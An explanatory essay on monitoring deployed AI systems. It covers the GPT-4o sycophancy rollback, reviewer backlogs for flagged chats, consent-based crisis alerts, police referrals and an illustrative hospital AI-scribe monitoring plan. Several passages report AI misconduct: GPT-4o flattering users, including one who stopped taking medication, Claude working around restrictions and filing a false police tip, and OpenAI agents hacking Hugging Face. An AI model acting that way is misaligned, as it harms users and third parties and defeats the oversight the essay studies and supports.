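OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It soon proved excessively flattering. OpenAI explained the fault in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The company had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

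Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it without including a test for flattery among those that decide a release. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, which had also helped to cause the fault.

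Once complaints had spread, OpenAI reduced the flattery on Sunday 27 April by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which was still usable, so the rollback took only about a day. The rollback corrected later replies, but it did not help a user who had already stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement.

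OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Whether it does will depend partly on its incentives and staffing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that companies gain from products that users enjoy, and that OpenAI had substantially cut its safety staff in the year before the update. The cuts may have made the mistake more likely, but the timing alone does not prove it.

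### A review team that cannot keep up

The GPT-4o fault affected almost everyone, so OpenAI could fix it without reading individual conversations. Deciding whether one person is in danger takes human judgement, and the number of reviewers is limited. According to the headline of a Pulitzer Center article, the small OpenAI team that reviews disturbing chats reads the darkest ones "too late to help".

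A team that can read only nine of every ten new flags will have a backlog equal to ten days of flags after 100 days. If it reads the oldest flags first, it will take about 11 days to reach a message flagged on day 100.

Hiring more reviewers alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The example detector for rare events described earlier produces about 11,300 flags a week for every million users, most of them false. At ten minutes per flag and 35 hours a week, a service would need 54 reviewers per million users, or about 49,000 for 900 million. If a much stricter detector wrongly flagged only one unaffected user in 10,000 and found half of those affected, about 3,600 reviewers could check the flags from 900 million users, but the other half of the people in danger would go unflagged.

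A better method is to sort the flags by urgency. Reviewers would start with people who describe explicit plans for that night, and the chatbot would respond immediately to everyone else the detector flags. The provider should also treat waiting time as an indicator with its own threshold. If urgent cases wait longer than an hour, for example, managers could move staff from less urgent work. OpenAI has set a one-hour goal for reviewing the safety notices it sends to people's chosen contacts.

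### A false tip to the police

A company may be held responsible for harm its AI agents cause to people who never used its product. Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

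In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

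The delay is hard to excuse, even though the incident caused no damage. Agents leave logs, so a monitor can check for unauthorised forms or messages within minutes. The police could not easily have discovered the source of the tip, and if it had seemed credible, detectives could have spent those two months investigating it. A single action of this kind should be enough to trigger a response. A company can also block an agent from submitting anything to an outside site without staff approval. Suspending internet access is a broader restriction, and it makes evaluations less realistic.

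OpenAI responded faster to a more serious incident in the same month, but that incident also began with a missed warning. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI found evidence on the 20th that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on the 21st, two days after the alert. The company admitted that earlier signals could have led to a quicker response.

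### From a count to one person

A provider can learn about a population by counting distressed users, but when it starts intervening in individual users' lives, both false alarms and missed dangers can cause harm.

| Response | Who learns of it | User's agreement | Possible harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line shown in the chat | Only the user | Hardly needed | Irritation, or a feeling of rejection |
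| Message to a chosen contact | One adult | The user agrees in advance | Embarrassment or a strained friendship |
| Alert to parents | Parents with a linked account | Depends on the family | Conflict at home |
| Referral to the police | The authorities | None | A frightening or violent visit |

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains how ChatGPT carries out the mildest of these responses. When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT suggests professional help and names a service, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI admits that this works less reliably in long conversations, where ChatGPT may name a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. In other cases, the company's classifiers underestimated how serious the content was and failed to block it.

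OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, added in May 2026, that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no transcript or details. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through.

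The human review greatly reduces false alarms. Only 12 per cent of the example detector's flags are right. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the true flags and 5 per cent of the false ones. Of every million users, 1,714 would then qualify for a notice, and 71 per cent of them would be at risk. But the reviewers would have dismissed 135 people who were at risk, and the detector would have missed another 150.

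Requiring consent also reduces the number of cases in which OpenAI can notify someone. If only 5 per cent of the people at risk had nominated a contact, it could do so for about 61 of the 1,215 whom reviewers correctly identified. The loneliest users may have nobody to nominate. Even so, prior consent is the right condition for adults, because users can choose someone safe, and those who fear exposure can leave the feature off and still talk to the chatbot.

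It is easier to justify alerting parents without giving teenagers the same freedom to refuse, because parents are responsible for their children. But an alert can endanger a teenager whose parents are abusive. A company that offers these alerts also has a duty to make them reliable, because a parent who expects a warning may take silence as a sign that all is well. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on the October tests in which no alert reached the parent accounts. OpenAI should therefore tell parents how often alerts fail.

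The hardest decision is whether to refer a user to the police. Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI sent conversations to a small team when it detected that a user was planning to harm others. The team could ban the account, and could refer the case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer people who were a danger only to themselves, because the conversations were private.

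OpenAI's systems detected the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025, and the company banned it without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian police say Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. Some urged the company's leaders to do so, according to Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*. OpenAI said the conversations had not met its criteria for a referral.

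OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) reports 37 lawsuits in California alleging that the shooter used ChatGPT to help plan the attack and that the company ignored warnings. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI has since described more flexible criteria for referring an imminent and credible risk, with help from experts.

The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because reviewers had to make it among many other violent conversations. Suppose they read 5,000 such cases in a year, and five of the users are planning an attack. If reviewers recognise four of the five and wrongly report only 2 per cent of the others, the police receive 104 names, of which 100 are wrong. Many people would accept 25 discreet inquiries into the wrong people for each real attacker found, but far fewer would accept 25 armed raids on novelists,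 angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts.

How readily a provider should refer people to the police therefore depends on what the police will do next. Providers and police could agree on a graded procedure that starts with a quiet check by officers trained in mental health. When staff disagree, as they did here, providers could also ask an outside clinician to decide. A ban is a poor substitute for either step. It stops the person from using that account, but it also stops the provider from monitoring the danger and gets no one help.

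Self-harm is different because the person at risk is also the person whose privacy is at stake. A police visit can also worsen a suicidal crisis. OpenAI's refusal to refer these cases to the police when the user is an adult is defensible if the user can get other help. For every kind of referral, the provider should tell users the rule in advance and have outsiders audit a sample of cases, including those in which it decided not to act.

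### A monitoring plan for an AI scribe

Suppose a hospital with 200 doctors wants to introduce an AI scribe. It randomly picks 100 doctors to use the scribe for six months and uses the other 100 as a comparison group. The doctors with the scribe see about 20,000 patients a month, a tenth of them with an interpreter. All the numbers below are illustrative, and another hospital would have to set its own. The first four indicators measure harm, and the last three measure benefit.

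| Indicator | Data source | Cadence | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors: share of drafts with a mistake that could injure the patient | Clinicians compare 400 random drafts with the audio | Monthly | 14 of 400 |
| Serious errors in visits with an interpreter | The same check on 300 such drafts | Quarterly | 12 of 300 |
| Errors that doctors miss: share of serious draft errors still in the signed note | Drafts and signed notes from the monthly sample | Every six months | 40% |
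| Misused recordings: share that someone opened without permission or kept too long | Access and deletion logs | Daily, automatic | One recording |
| Time saved: minutes a day spent on notes, compared with doctors without the scribe | Timestamps in the record system | Monthly, decision at six months | 15 minutes |
| Attention: share of patients who say the doctor listened fully, compared with the other group | Survey of 2,000 patients per group | Monthly, decision at six months | 5 percentage points |
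| Complete plans: share of notes with every agreed test, referral and dose, compared with the other group | Audio and notes from 400 visits per group | Monthly, decision at six months | 5 percentage points |

A harm indicator triggers action when it reaches its threshold. A benefit indicator fails if its whole 95 per cent interval is below its threshold after six months. The next table lists who does what in each case.

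| Indicator | Owner | Response | Privacy measure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | Head of patient safety | Roll back within a day and recheck notes written since the last update | Two named clinicians listen inside the hospital's system, and audio lasts 30 days | Rate to patients each quarter, faults to the vendor at once |
| Errors with an interpreter | Head of interpreting services | Stop using the scribe in these visits until a new version passes | The record shows only that an interpreter took part, not the patient's ethnicity | Rate to these patients in their own languages |
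| Errors that doctors miss | Medical director | Make doctors confirm each dose and retrain them | Results cover departments, never individual doctors | Rate to all doctors and the hospital board |
| Misused recordings | Data protection officer | Block access the same day and investigate | Logs record who opened a file, not what it contained | Affected patients, and the authority where the law requires it |
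| Time saved | Head of outpatient care | Withdraw, unless another benefit reaches its threshold | Only daily totals per doctor leave the record system | Result to staff and the public |
| Attention | Head of nursing | Change how doctors use the scribe, then repeat the survey once | Answers carry a random code and no name | Result to patients and the public |
| Complete plans | Head of medical records | Ask the vendor for a correction, and withdraw if it fails | Patients in both groups consent to recording | Result to the vendor and the public |

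The threshold of 14 serious errors a month is based on the scribe normally making one in 2 per cent of drafts, or eight in a sample of 400. If that rate hasn't changed, the hospital will reach the threshold in about 3 per cent of months, so it has roughly a one in three chance of a false alarm in a year. If the rate doubles, the hospital has a 73 per cent chance of noticing in the first month and a 93 per cent chance within two. If the rate for patients with interpreters rises from 2 to 5 per cent, the hospital has an 82 per cent chance of detecting it within one quarter.

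The measure of errors that doctors miss is much less precise, because six months of samples will contain only about 48 serious errors. A result of 40 per cent could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The measure is still worth having, because IMDRF warns that over-reliance may develop slowly and go unnoticed in early use. IMDRF also lists "verification fatigue", in which people tire of checking a machine's work.

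The hospital should act on a confirmed injury without waiting for statistical evidence. Serious harm to one patient because of the scribe is enough reason to suspend it while the hospital investigates, and may also start a legal deadline for reporting the incident.

The recordings from the comparison group also let the hospital check whether signed notes contain fewer errors with the scribe than without it. Doctors make mistakes in notes they write themselves, so without this comparison the hospital might withdraw a scribe that is safer than the old method. If serious errors appear in 3 per cent of signed notes without the scribe and 1 per cent with it, the scribe has made the records safer, even though it makes mistakes in 2 per cent of drafts.

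The owners should rehearse the plan before launch. The vendor could load a version with a known fault into a test system, and the hospital could measure how long it takes to find the fault, reach the owner and restore the old version.

At ten minutes for each recording, the checks would take about 88 hours a month during the trial. If the scribe saves each of the 100 doctors 15 minutes a day, they gain about 500 hours a month, so the checks would use up almost a fifth of the time saved. The hospital should count the checking time when it decides whether to keep the scribe.
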